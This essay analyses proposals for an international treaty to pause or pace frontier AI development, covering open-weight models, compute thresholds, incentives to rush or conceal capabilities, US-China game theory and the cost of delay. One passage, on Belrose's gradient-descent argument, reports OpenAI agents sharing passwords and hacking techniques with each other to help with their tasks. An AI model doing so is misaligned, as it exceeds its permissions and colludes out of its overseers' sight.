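"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) applied a six-step framework for assessing the risk that open models add beyond existing technology. It examined seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The paper notes that these studies weren't necessarily flawed, only that they did not establish an added risk by themselves.

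Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to two cases and reached different conclusions. They judged that open models added little risk when used to find software flaws, because attackers already had good automated tools, defenders could use AI too, and no criminals were known to have successfully used open models for this purpose. They found a considerable added risk for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, easily get around any safeguards, and run the result on a phone or laptop. For the same reason, they thought it was too late to stop these models from spreading. They recommended action against versions made specifically for abuse and against the distribution of the images.

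The assessment of software flaws is now out of date. It was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox took place in a controlled test, but they are the kind of evidence the fourth step requires, and anyone repeating the assessment would have to consider them.

The framework has a larger gap for a treaty about loss of control, because Kapoor and colleagues explicitly leave out scenarios in which AI takes over, which they call speculative. They also say that the framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't address unforeseen dangers. Their basic question is still useful here. If closed developers already have an AI system that can automate research, an open copy could run in many more places, some of them beyond anyone's supervision. The open release could create a new danger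 if the closed developers can control their own copies, but it may add little to a catastrophe already under way if they can't.

### The open-weights letter

On 24 July 2026, four days before AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies defended open models in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just come close to matching the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models.

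The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" that would stifle competition or push innovation overseas. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in open models, and that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure. They conceded that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They wanted protections based on "real and demonstrated harms".

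Willison counted 235 companies among the signatories by early August (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Axios reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although they offer mostly closed models, and that Anthropic stayed out (*Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026).

Many of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that open models produce a quarter of the tokens AI generates. Tom's Hardware (2026) explains that many organisations run these models on their own machines and, unlike Google and Amazon, have not designed AI chips they could use instead of Nvidia's. Cloud companies can rent out computers to run open models, and startups can build products on them without paying for a closed one. Anthropic's absence also served its interests, since open models compete with the ones it sells. The arguments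 therefore have to be judged mostly on their merits, not on the reputations of the companies making them.

These arguments work better against a national ban than against a conditional treaty. Banning Chinese models in American offices would hurt those offices and leave the models available to criminals, as Dario Amodei also argued in his reply for Anthropic three days later. A treaty could bind the Chinese developers. The demand for demonstrated harms is harder to reconcile with a treaty, because the treaty's trigger is supposed to operate before a catastrophe. Still, OpenAI signed this letter and endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* within days, so at least one company saw no contradiction between defending open weights and preparing to slow automated AI research.

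### Exemptions, testing and controlled access

Treaty advocates can answer much of the objection by exempting small training runs, though how much this helps depends on the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues collected proposals by Miotti and Wasil, Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take very different amounts of time to reach the proposed thresholds.

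| Oversight begins at | Proposal | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ operations | Miotti and Wasil | 2 days |
| 10²² operations | Scher and colleagues | 18 days |
| 10²³ operations | Bilge | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ operations | Trager and colleagues | 5 years |
| 10²⁵ operations | PauseAI | 50 years |

PauseAI's threshold would never affect a department with 16 chips, but the department could exceed Miotti and Wasil's in a weekend. The exemption also does not help a company such as Moonshot, which makes Kimi and releases models near the frontier. Those open models matter most for competition, and a treaty would focus on them most.

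Amodei proposed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. The tests would apply equally to open and closed models above a certain capability and exempt weaker ones, such as those from startups and universities. He thought testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part. He also rejected the signatories' assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and in biology he feared the opposite, as IFP does.

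*Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that developers release models more or less openly depending on how safe they have shown the models to be. It found large differences in developers' safety practices and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly, though a treaty could supply such a standard.

A developer could also keep the weights private and give selected outsiders access to the model. Under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, vetted organisations get early use of its cyber models to find and fix security flaws, The Next Web reports. A treaty could extend such arrangements to academics and require companies to keep old models available so that others could repeat experiments. This would preserve much of the scientific value of openness but do little for competition. Somebody would also have to decide who qualified, and a critic of the company,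 or a university in a country on bad terms with Washington, might have trouble getting access.

The best argument for accepting these drawbacks is that nobody can undo a mistaken release. Removing an open model's safeguards takes little skill or money, and according to CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, users had already posted thousands of versions of advanced open models without safeguards on Hugging Face. If regulators wrongly hold back a harmless model for six months, its users get it six months late, whereas after wrongly allowing the release of a dangerous one, regulators can only strengthen society's defences. This justifies testing the strongest open models before release and requiring a larger safety margin than for a closed model, which its developer can still withdraw. It doesn't justify holding back every model, because most are nowhere near dangerous and each delay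 has drawbacks.

### How a trigger would treat open developers

Closed developers will probably be the first to reach whatever danger threshold a treaty sets. Suppose one reaches that threshold in January, when the best open-weight model is about three months behind. If the treaty then halts all large training runs, open developers have to stop even though their models are only as capable as the leader's were in October. They would lose the chance to catch up because of a danger another developer created.

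If instead the treaty halts only the company that crossed the line, an open developer might cross it too in April and publish the weights. The treaty would then have stopped a model that its owner could monitor and switch off, but not one that nobody could recall.

Scholefield and colleagues' procedure partly avoids both problems, because it applies to each model separately. The open developer could continue in January and would face its own pause in April. For this to work, the compute threshold must be well below what the closed developer used. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer needs about a quarter less compute to reach the same ability three months later. It may need much less if it can train on the leader's outputs (distillation).

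The wording also has a loophole. It requires states to pause only the development of a risky model, and publishing the weights of a half-finished model might not count as development. A treaty could close this loophole with one more sentence forbidding release during the pause. This rule would be far narrower than a general ban on open weights and would never apply to most open developers.

A common ceiling on capability would let open developers catch up before they had to stop, though they might need longer than three months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a race in which the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less to learn, so a paused leader stays ahead for longer than its original lead suggests. Gan's model is about rival countries, but open developers learn from closed ones in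 much the same way. The extra time would help inspectors prepare but frustrate open developers who had done nothing wrong.

A ceiling is harder to enforce on an open model because people can improve the model after release. A model just below the ceiling in April might be above it by June, after thousands of users had trained it further. MIRI's cap of 10²³ operations on such training is meant to prevent this, though 16 unregistered H100s could reach the cap in about six months. The ceiling would therefore have to be somewhat lower for released models than for models that stay with their developers. Open developers could fairly complain of unequal treatment, but the reason for it would be what people can do with released weights.

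Missing even one dangerous open model could do serious harm to open research itself. Scher and colleagues can exempt small groups of chips because they expect to act before anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that, under a similar set of restrictions, once such models exist, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run one. The university with 16 H100s would then lose its exemption, even if it had never downloaded the model.

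## Whether a treaty would provoke the race it is meant to prevent

Governments and companies that expect a treaty can change their plans long before it restricts them, and some of these changes could make AI more dangerous. A company might rush to finish a powerful model while that is still legal, or organise its research so that nobody can show it has reached the treaty's trigger. It might move to a country that hasn't signed, or stockpile chips for when the limits end. Much of this would be legal, so inspectors could not prevent it even if they caught every violation.

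### Belrose's case against a pause

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made an early version of this argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), which opposed proposals to stop training models stronger than GPT-4. She wrote that researchers make AI safer by testing it and correcting the faults they find, and that a pause would leave them testing ideas on old models. Safety researchers had no general-purpose models to study before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and she thought their theories from that period helped little. She also argued that a pause would push research underground and into countries with weaker rules. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, so AI might advance very suddenly once the pause ended, leaving little time to correct mistakes.

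Much of this argument depends on the pause being badly designed. Belrose expected that any realistic pause would leave out some major powers and allow research on better chips to continue. MIRI's draft would bind the United States and China and restrict chip research, so fewer of her objections apply to it. She also opposed a global pause, but mainly because she feared the kind of government that would be needed to enforce it.

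Her prediction about what would happen without a pause has held up less well. She thought sudden progress was unlikely in that case because additional computing power brings diminishing returns. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI assistance, so the sudden progress she feared might happen even without a pause. If development stops, researchers will also have much stronger models than GPT-4 to study.

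She was also confident that gradient descent, which adjusts a model during training, would almost surely weaken any secret harmful plans, because they don't help the model perform well. This reasoning doesn't cover harmful behaviour that improves performance. According to Jack Clark's *Import AI 468* (2026), OpenAI's agents sent each other messages sharing passwords and hacking techniques, which helped them with their tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Clark quotes, believes OpenAI then kept training the same models. If he is right, training may have rewarded this sharing, because it raised the agents' scores.

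The heads of the leading companies have also moved a little closer to supporting a pause. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate one if every competitor paused too. In July, Sam Altman told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But, as Belrose predicted, no state has agreed to anything of the kind.

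### Rushing before the trigger

The pauses that Belrose opposed would have started at once. A conditional treaty sets limits that may not apply for years, which gives developers time to react. Climate economists have studied a similar problem, which Hans-Werner Sinn named the green paradox in 2008. If a government announces strict limits on coal ten years ahead, coal left in the ground loses value, so mine owners sell more of it now. The price falls, power stations burn more, and emissions rise before the limits start.

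Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf tested this idea in *Should We Be Worried About the Green Paradox?* (2014). They studied the US Acid Rain Program, which Congress passed in 1990 to limit sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants starting in 1995. The theory predicts that mines, especially those with high-sulphur coal, would try to sell more before the limits took effect. Coal prices did fall, and there was some evidence that plants burned more coal, but none that they burned more high-sulphur coal. The economists concluded that the mechanism might be real but that market conditions and other regulations had prevented a green paradox.

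Neither Sinn nor the coal study discusses AI, so applying this to an AI treaty is an inference. There is reason to expect a stronger effect with AI, because a mine owner is only getting rid of something that will lose value, whereas an AI company may be acquiring something that will gain value. Suppose being ahead is worth $10 billion a year to a company, and a halt keeps companies in their existing order. The lead would be worth $5 billion over a six-month halt and $100 billion over a ten-year one, so a longer halt gives companies more reason to speed up development before it starts.

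However, AI developers may already be going almost as fast as they can, whereas a mine may have spare capacity. *Pacing the Frontier* describes companies and countries as being under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down. If so, a treaty couldn't speed them up much, although a company could still move chips from serving customers to training, or skip safety tests. Investors might even slow the race by refusing to pay for an enormous data centre if they expected a treaty to limit its use.

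A treaty encourages a sprint before it takes effect if it gives long notice, exempts models that already exist, and then freezes everyone's position. A common ceiling reduces the incentive to sprint because followers can catch up with the winner. Modest limits that apply from signature, such as the minimum share of compute for safety research that Lifland and colleagues suggest, would also help, as existing regulations seem to have helped with coal.

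Negotiators can also backdate any exemption. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date fell more than a year before states could sign the treaty, so no state could qualify as a nuclear-weapon state with a last-minute test. An AI treaty could likewise exempt only models finished before negotiations began. MIRI's draft has no trigger, but developers could still rush during negotiations.

### Staying below the trigger

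Once a treaty has a trigger, developers who want to avoid a halt have reason to make their AI look less capable than it is. A company might keep its best model for internal use, or leave a person nominally in charge of work that AI has done. Belrose expected developers to exploit the definition of a "frontier" model, for instance by building a model with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently. Even if inspectors can check compliance, that does little to solve this problem, because a company that hasn't visibly reached the trigger has few restrictions to comply with.

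Secrecy also makes restraint harder for competitors. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two companies whose AI may advance faster than safety research, and find that a slowdown is harder to sustain when the companies can hide their internal capabilities until they release a product. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) considers a company whose warning about a hazard reaches a rival as well as the people who could reduce the danger. The warning contains no technical instructions, but the rival may still infer from it that the company has made progress. A company approaching a treaty's trigger would therefore have a commercial reason, as well as a legal one, to keep quiet.

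Who has an incentive to misreport depends on what the trigger does, though this too is an inference that these models don't test. If the trigger stops only the company that reaches it, the leader will want to conceal its progress. If it freezes everyone at their current level, the leader may want to declare the danger early, and its rivals will deny it. If it lets everyone advance to the same ceiling, neither the leader nor its rivals gain much from misreporting, because the rivals can still catch up.

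A trigger based on one published test encourages developers to tune their models or paperwork to that test, and one that covers only released models encourages them to delay release. Negotiators can weaken both incentives by having evaluators work permanently inside the companies, as Amodei proposes, and examine models during training. They can also require any developer above a compute threshold to show that it has not reached the trigger, so that missing evidence counts against the developer. Penalizing concealment more heavily than honest reporting would also help. Obsolete tests need replacing, but each replacement gives developers another chance to argue for an easier test.

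### Moving to states outside the treaty

Belrose predicted that a pause in Western countries would drive away the researchers who cared least about safety. They might not need to emigrate, because they could work from home for a foreign company or secretly rent chips abroad. Governments that had not paused would encourage them, hoping to get ahead. AI research would continue with fewer precautions, and pressure to end the pause would grow as the other countries caught up.

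This is a serious objection to a treaty that leaves out either the United States or China. If both join, a company that wants to leave has far fewer places to go. It can move its researchers easily, but it also needs thousands of specialised chips, and the coalition in MIRI's draft would control their export. An outsider might still buy chips before the treaty took effect, and the export controls would become less effective as training became more efficient.

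A treaty makes relocation more attractive if its rules apply only to data centres on members' territory. Members could counter this by also applying the rules to their own companies working abroad and requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who rent large amounts of compute. The treaty could also come into force only after a few named countries had ratified it, so that no country had to stop while a major rival remained free to continue, though this might badly delay the treaty if one of them hesitated. Countries that could otherwise gain by staying outside would have more reason to join if members received benefits such as access to computing power for permitted uses.

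### A jump when the limits end

Belrose used the term "hardware overhang" for the accumulation of better chips during a pause. She estimated that the computing power available for a given price was doubling every 2.5 years, so the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately.

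Better methods could add much more. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, which is equivalent to tripling the supply. If both rates continued for T years, the same budget would buy more effective compute by a factor of

2^(T/2.5) × 3^T

| Length of halt | Better chips only | Better chips and methods |
|---|---|---|
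| 1 year | 1.3 times | 4 times |
| 3 years | 2.3 times | 62 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | about 940,000 times |

The ten-year figure is far too speculative to plan with, but the table shows that the size of the jump depends mainly on whether a treaty restricts research on methods. A long compute cap that leaves research unrestricted could end in a very abrupt jump. MIRI's restrictions on research and chips would prevent most of the build-up, but they would also cause the harm to open science that critics fear. A halt of a few months raises little concern whether or not it restricts research.

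Developers would also have made these improvements without a treaty, and perhaps more of them, since they could have tested their ideas on larger models. The added danger comes from using the improvements all at once, and a treaty can reduce that danger by raising its compute limits in steps. If governments doubled the limit every three months, they would release a fourfold backlog in about six months and a 62-fold backlog in about eighteen, ignoring further progress in the meantime. Belrose doubted that politicians would raise the limits in such an orderly way, and thought that even a gradual release would leave chips improving faster than they would have without the pause.

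Developers who kept improving their models slowly would build up a smaller backlog than developers who stopped. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball describes the slowdown he has in mind as temporary, with AI still advancing much faster than it does today. That kind of pacing would cause little overhang. A sudden release would be more likely if a treaty had a fixed expiry date, allowed withdrawal at short notice, or let members stockpile unmonitored chips.

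### Two states choosing whether to race

Whether states would want to race or halt depends partly on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose the United States and China each choose between the two. Winning the race is worth 100 to a state and losing is worth 40. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, worth 70 on average. If both halt, each also gets 70. A catastrophe is worth nothing to either, and it has probability p if both race and q if only one does. A state's expected results are then

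both halt: 70
both race: 70 × (1 − p)
race alone: 100 × (1 − q)
halt alone: 40 × (1 − q)

The figures are invented, but different risks produce games that call for very different treaties.

| p and q | Race alone | Both halt | Both race | Halt alone | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 90 | 70 | 56 | 36 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 and 0.35 | 65 | 70 | 35 | 26 | Assurance game |
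| 0.5 and 0.1 | 90 | 70 | 35 | 36 | Chicken |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a shared halt to a shared race. A treaty doesn't change this unless cheating has consequences. Suppose a shared halt is worth 70 to each state, an even race is worth 56, and cheating is worth 90 if the other state doesn't respond in time. If the other state resumes racing when it detects cheating, and has a probability x of doing so early enough to make the race even again, cheating is worth 90 − 34x on average. This is less than 70 once x exceeds about 59 percent. Good inspection can therefore make the treaty work, provided the other state can restart quickly.

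A treaty could also reduce the advantage of winning the race. If the winner had to share enough to lower the value of winning from 100 to 80 and raise the value of losing from 40 to 60, a state that cheated would gain only 2 points, compared with 20 before. At 75 and 65, each state would do better to halt regardless of what the other did. A believable promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore replace much of the inspection and punishment that a treaty would otherwise need.

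In the assurance game, each state prefers to halt if the other halts, since halting is then worth 70 to it and racing 65, and prefers to race if the other races. A treaty therefore mainly has to convince each side that the other will comply. With these values, a state should halt if it is more than about 64 percent confident that the other will. Inspectors can provide that confidence, and penalties matter much less. An article in Fortune (2026) describes competition over AI as this kind of game, a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

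In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Similarly, each state would most like to race alone, but if its rival is determined to race, it does slightly better by halting (36) than by racing (35). A treaty could give both states 70, but cheating would be as tempting as in the prisoner's dilemma. The threat to resume racing would no longer be credible, because carrying it out would hurt the state that made it. Enforcement would have to come from something else, such as cutting off the cheat's supply of chips.

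A very low risk of catastrophe can remove the reason for a treaty. A comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that both sides may then prefer a shared race to a shared halt. If a shared halt were worth 65 instead of 70, perhaps because people waited longer for cures, both states would prefer to race whenever p was below about 7 percent. Accelerationists who consider catastrophe very unlikely therefore see no dilemma for a treaty to solve.

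Published analyses of the US-China race disagree in much the same way. Philip Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most growth but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, low risk leads only to racing, high risk leads only to pacing, and risk in between can lead to either.

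This gives some support to conditional treaties, because a trigger could impose the restrictions once AI was dangerous enough for both states to want them. In the game, once q exceeds 30 percent, a state whose rival has halted does better to halt too. But Leicht's objection that AI will have become more valuable by then also applies. If winning were worth 200 and a shared halt still 70, racing alone would be the better choice until q reached 65 percent. The two governments may also disagree about q, and one that thinks it is low will be tempted to cheat even if the other is frightened enough to stop.

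### What rivals know about each other

The two-state game leaves out how carefully each side races. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

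A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team considers a rival's victory 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The state that valued winning at 100 and losing at 40 in the two-state game would have an enmity of 0.6.

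Capabilities in the model vary randomly between 0 and a number µ. When µ is small, cutting corners on safety matters more than skill. If µ is 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 percent | 42 percent |
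| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, which is another argument for sharing benefits. A treaty that merged several projects or kept new ones out would reduce the danger in these examples, though it would also reduce competition. More surprisingly, information about rivals' progress increases the danger, because a leading team that knows its rival is close behind takes fewer precautions in order to stay ahead.

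This seems to contradict the finding that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, but the models give competitors different options. In *Racing to the Precipice* they can't agree to stop, so news about a rival only affects how much risk they take. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a company can stop for good and still profit from the technology it already has. It continues roughly as long as the percentage increase in profits from a little more progress exceeds the chance that this progress will cause a disaster. For example, it continues if another month would raise profits by 3 percent and carry a 2 percent risk of disaster.

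*Racing to Ruin* models a race between two companies. If the danger eventually outweighs the gain from further progress, the race always ends by a definite point, provided that each company can see at once whether the other has stopped and knows that the other is rational. A company that stops at that point knows that its rival will notice and stop too. Both may race until disaster is certain if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if they trust each other so little that each suspects its rival would never stop. *Racing to Ruin* notes that the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China.

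Better monitoring can at first make companies less likely to stop. When trust is moderate, a company that can find out fairly quickly whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring removes the problem. States could reduce it by slowing down in small matched steps, so that neither side gives up much before it can check the other.

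Taken together, these models suggest that inspectors should report whether each country is complying but keep its exact progress secret. For instance, they could confirm that both countries were below an agreed ceiling without revealing which was closer to it. This is an inference from models with very different assumptions, and the secrecy would be hard to maintain if a country could learn its rival's position from spies or from published AI models.

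### Irving's argument for stopping alone

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argued in August 2026 that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier laboratory. "We are not in a Prisoners Dilemma," he wrote in a post quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He thought the situation was already very dangerous, and that if one company or researcher stopped, others would find it easier to stop. He added that this was not true in general and depended on the level of danger. Mowshowitz did not agree that AI had reached that point, but was much less sure than two weeks earlier.

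The game of chicken includes the first part of Irving's argument. A state whose rival is racing gets 36 by halting and 35 by continuing, so it should halt even if nobody follows. But halting is better by only one point. *Pause from behind losing heroically* suggests that a second-rate superintelligence could be extremely useful to the side that is behind. A state that halts would not have one, so it might end up worse off than a state that races and loses. If losing by halting were worth 38 instead of 40, halting alone would give 34.2, slightly less than the 35 from continuing.

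He also argues that stopping can change what rivals do, which a game with simultaneous choices leaves out. Suppose a rival is racing but will follow a halt with probability z. In the assurance game, halting first is worth 70z + 26(1 − z), which beats the 35 from a shared race if z is above about 20 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is about 59 percent. A company or country that thinks the danger is great therefore needs only a modest chance of being followed to justify halting first.

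In 2023, in the comments on her essay, Belrose objected that advocates could not assume a temporary pause would lead to a global one just because they called it a stopgap. The essayist Scott Alexander made a related argument in *Against SURA* (October 2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for the view that safety-minded companies should stop at once even if the race continues without them. He prefers a global pause, but if governments can't agree on one, he wants those companies to keep their lead and use it for safety research at the last possible moment, when they have very advanced AI to study.

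Irving replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company could pause training for a limited time and resume if others did not join in. Its staff could work on safety and products in the meantime, so the company would not have to dismiss them or give up its place. It could also define the pause to suit its own organisation, which is simpler than negotiating a definition with competitors. The pause would test whether rivals were willing to follow, though the company might still lose several months of its lead.

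In his reply, Irving points out that a promise to pause if others do requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about one another, which they rarely do. A conditional treaty can help by naming a body to decide whether the condition has been met. Without one, each state could wait indefinitely for clearer proof that the other had stopped.

### Losing the lead to China

The most common objection to slowing down in the United States is that China would take the lead. Amodei makes it in the second part of his essay, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Nicholas Decker, in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), applies similar reasoning to companies. He argues that a company needs a lead to take expensive precautions, so if the leaders paused, others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. An AI company sponsored his post, though he says this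 did not affect his views.

The objection is sound when applied to a unilateral American halt. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the US leads by four to eight months and would lose that lead if it halted for more than about a year, unless China stopped as well. Vitalik Buterin is uncomfortable with the alternative of trying to stay ahead. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that Alexander's plan to keep the responsible companies ahead is almost the same as openly racing for American dominance, because both assume that "we are the good guys" and should therefore accelerate.

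In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland argues that the short US lead is a reason to seek a treaty. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US could slow down without being overtaken. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the US is serious, then trying very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, he thinks the US should resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, likewise wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that the plan works only if countries carry it out together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

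If China is bound by the same limits and inspectors can check them, it can take the lead only by cheating or withdrawing from the treaty. The existing US lead offers some protection against both. Suppose inspectors need three months to discover secret training and American companies need two more to restart. China would gain at most about five months, which would leave it behind if the US lead had been eight months but could put it ahead if the lead had been four.

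A treaty that preserved this protection would be hard to sell to China, where commentators already suspect that safety is an excuse for keeping the country behind. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to offer a mutual deal and threaten to restrict trade if China refuses. A common ceiling would meet this objection, but the American lead would shrink as China approached the ceiling. Either country could then get ahead by cheating for a few months, so both would depend on fast inspections.

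A close race may also give the two countries more reason to agree. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has published the argument that a truce makes more sense the closer a contest for powerful military technology is. If both countries obtain transformative AI at around the same time, neither can easily dominate the other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close rivals also take the greatest risks when they don't cooperate, so both have more to lose from continuing to race.

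A right to resume development if the other side cheats would reassure both governments, but each would want to keep enough chips in reserve to exercise that right. Those chips would also make a sudden jump in AI development possible if the treaty collapsed. The governments could reduce this danger by keeping the reserves in monitored data centres and agreeing that, after a violation, the other side could use only enough computing power to match the cheat's progress. However, a country that feared it had discovered the cheating too late might use more than the agreed amount.

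## The cost of delay and the risk of permanent control

Even if every state obeyed a treaty and nobody rushed to get ahead of it, people would wait longer for the benefits of more advanced AI, and some would die waiting. Accelerationists think this is reason enough to reject a slowdown. Many critics also doubt that governments would ever give up the powers they took to enforce a treaty. If governments kept those powers, the delay could last indefinitely, and a delay that does fairly little harm in one year could do a great deal if it never ended.

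### Andreessen's manifesto

The best-known version of the argument comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His examples of what AI could fix include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

Andreessen also attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should be held back until there is good reason to think it safe. He blames it for blocking civilian nuclear power, which he calls perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He distrusts central planning for the reason the economist Friedrich Hayek gave, that knowledge is scattered among millions of people and no planner can gather it. On this view, a council that set the pace of AI would lack the knowledge to choose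 it well.

The manifesto considers the deaths a delay might cause but not those it might prevent. Andreessen does not estimate existential risk, and mentions it only as one name for what he calls a demoralization campaign. Medical regulators face the same choice when they withhold a promising drug until it has been tested. Some patients die waiting, but few people call this murder, because an untested drug could kill more.

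The concern that slowing AI would delay cures was less prominent in the dispute over *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics mostly complained about regulatory capture, empty moral posturing and naivety about China.

### Lives lost and lives saved

Suppose AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that now occur each year, starting the day it arrived. A treaty that delayed AI by a year would then lose 60 million lives. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, each percentage point the delay took off the risk of extinction would save 82 million lives on average. By this rough calculation, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the risk by about 0.73 percentage points.

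More generally, if AI would prevent a share s of all deaths and the delay lasts T years, the risk has to fall by

s × T × 0.73 percentage points

| Length of delay | AI prevents all deaths | Half of deaths | A tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.37 points | 0.18 points | 0.04 points |
| 1 year | 0.73 points | 0.37 points | 0.07 points |
| 5 years | 3.7 points | 1.8 points | 0.37 points |
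| 10 years | 7.3 points | 3.7 points | 0.73 points |

The assumptions behind the first column are very favorable to accelerationists, since new treatments need trials, factories and doctors. The calculation also treats all deaths as equally bad. If AI only gave people an ordinary old age, those who died waiting for it might lose 10 years each on average, while the average person would lose about 40 years to extinction. The one-year figure would then fall to about 0.18 points. If AI let everyone live for centuries, an 85-year-old who died waiting would lose about as much as anyone else, and the figure would return to 0.73.

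The break-even point also falls as AI becomes more dangerous, because an AI that killed everyone would not have saved the people who died during the delay. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction or worse at around 40 percent. If he is right, a one-year delay has to lower the risk by only about 0.44 percentage points to break even.

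The calculation so far counts only people now alive. If extinction would also prevent ten future lives for each present one, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the extinction risk from AI by about 0.07 percentage points. But McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligent AI could reduce risks from technologies such as synthetic biology, so delaying it could increase total risk if AI is the smaller danger. If AI would have removed a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction from other causes, each year of delay would have to lower the risk from AI by an extra 0.1 percentage points to compensate.

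These figures help explain why people disagree. If the whole risk is 0.38 percent, the experienced forecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, a one-year delay cannot reduce it by 0.73 points. If the risk is 3 percent, the AI experts' median, a one-year delay would have to remove about a quarter of it. People who accept the forecasters' estimate can still favour a delay, but only if they count future generations or expect AI to prevent fewer deaths.

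Longer delays are harder to justify because each year of delay leads to about as many deaths as the last, while safety research probably brings diminishing returns. Suppose the risk starts at 10 percent and halves every year. It falls by 5 percentage points in the first year, 2.5 in the second, 1.25 in the third and about 0.6 in the fourth. Governments should therefore wait three years if AI would prevent all deaths, and seven if it would prevent a tenth of them.

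### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth. He considers an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. As people get richer, they value extra money less relative to staying alive. They should stop using the AI once the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, exceeds the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

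In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. If running the AI carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, people should run it until this ratio reaches ten. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare (log utility), they should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they shouldn't run the AI at all.

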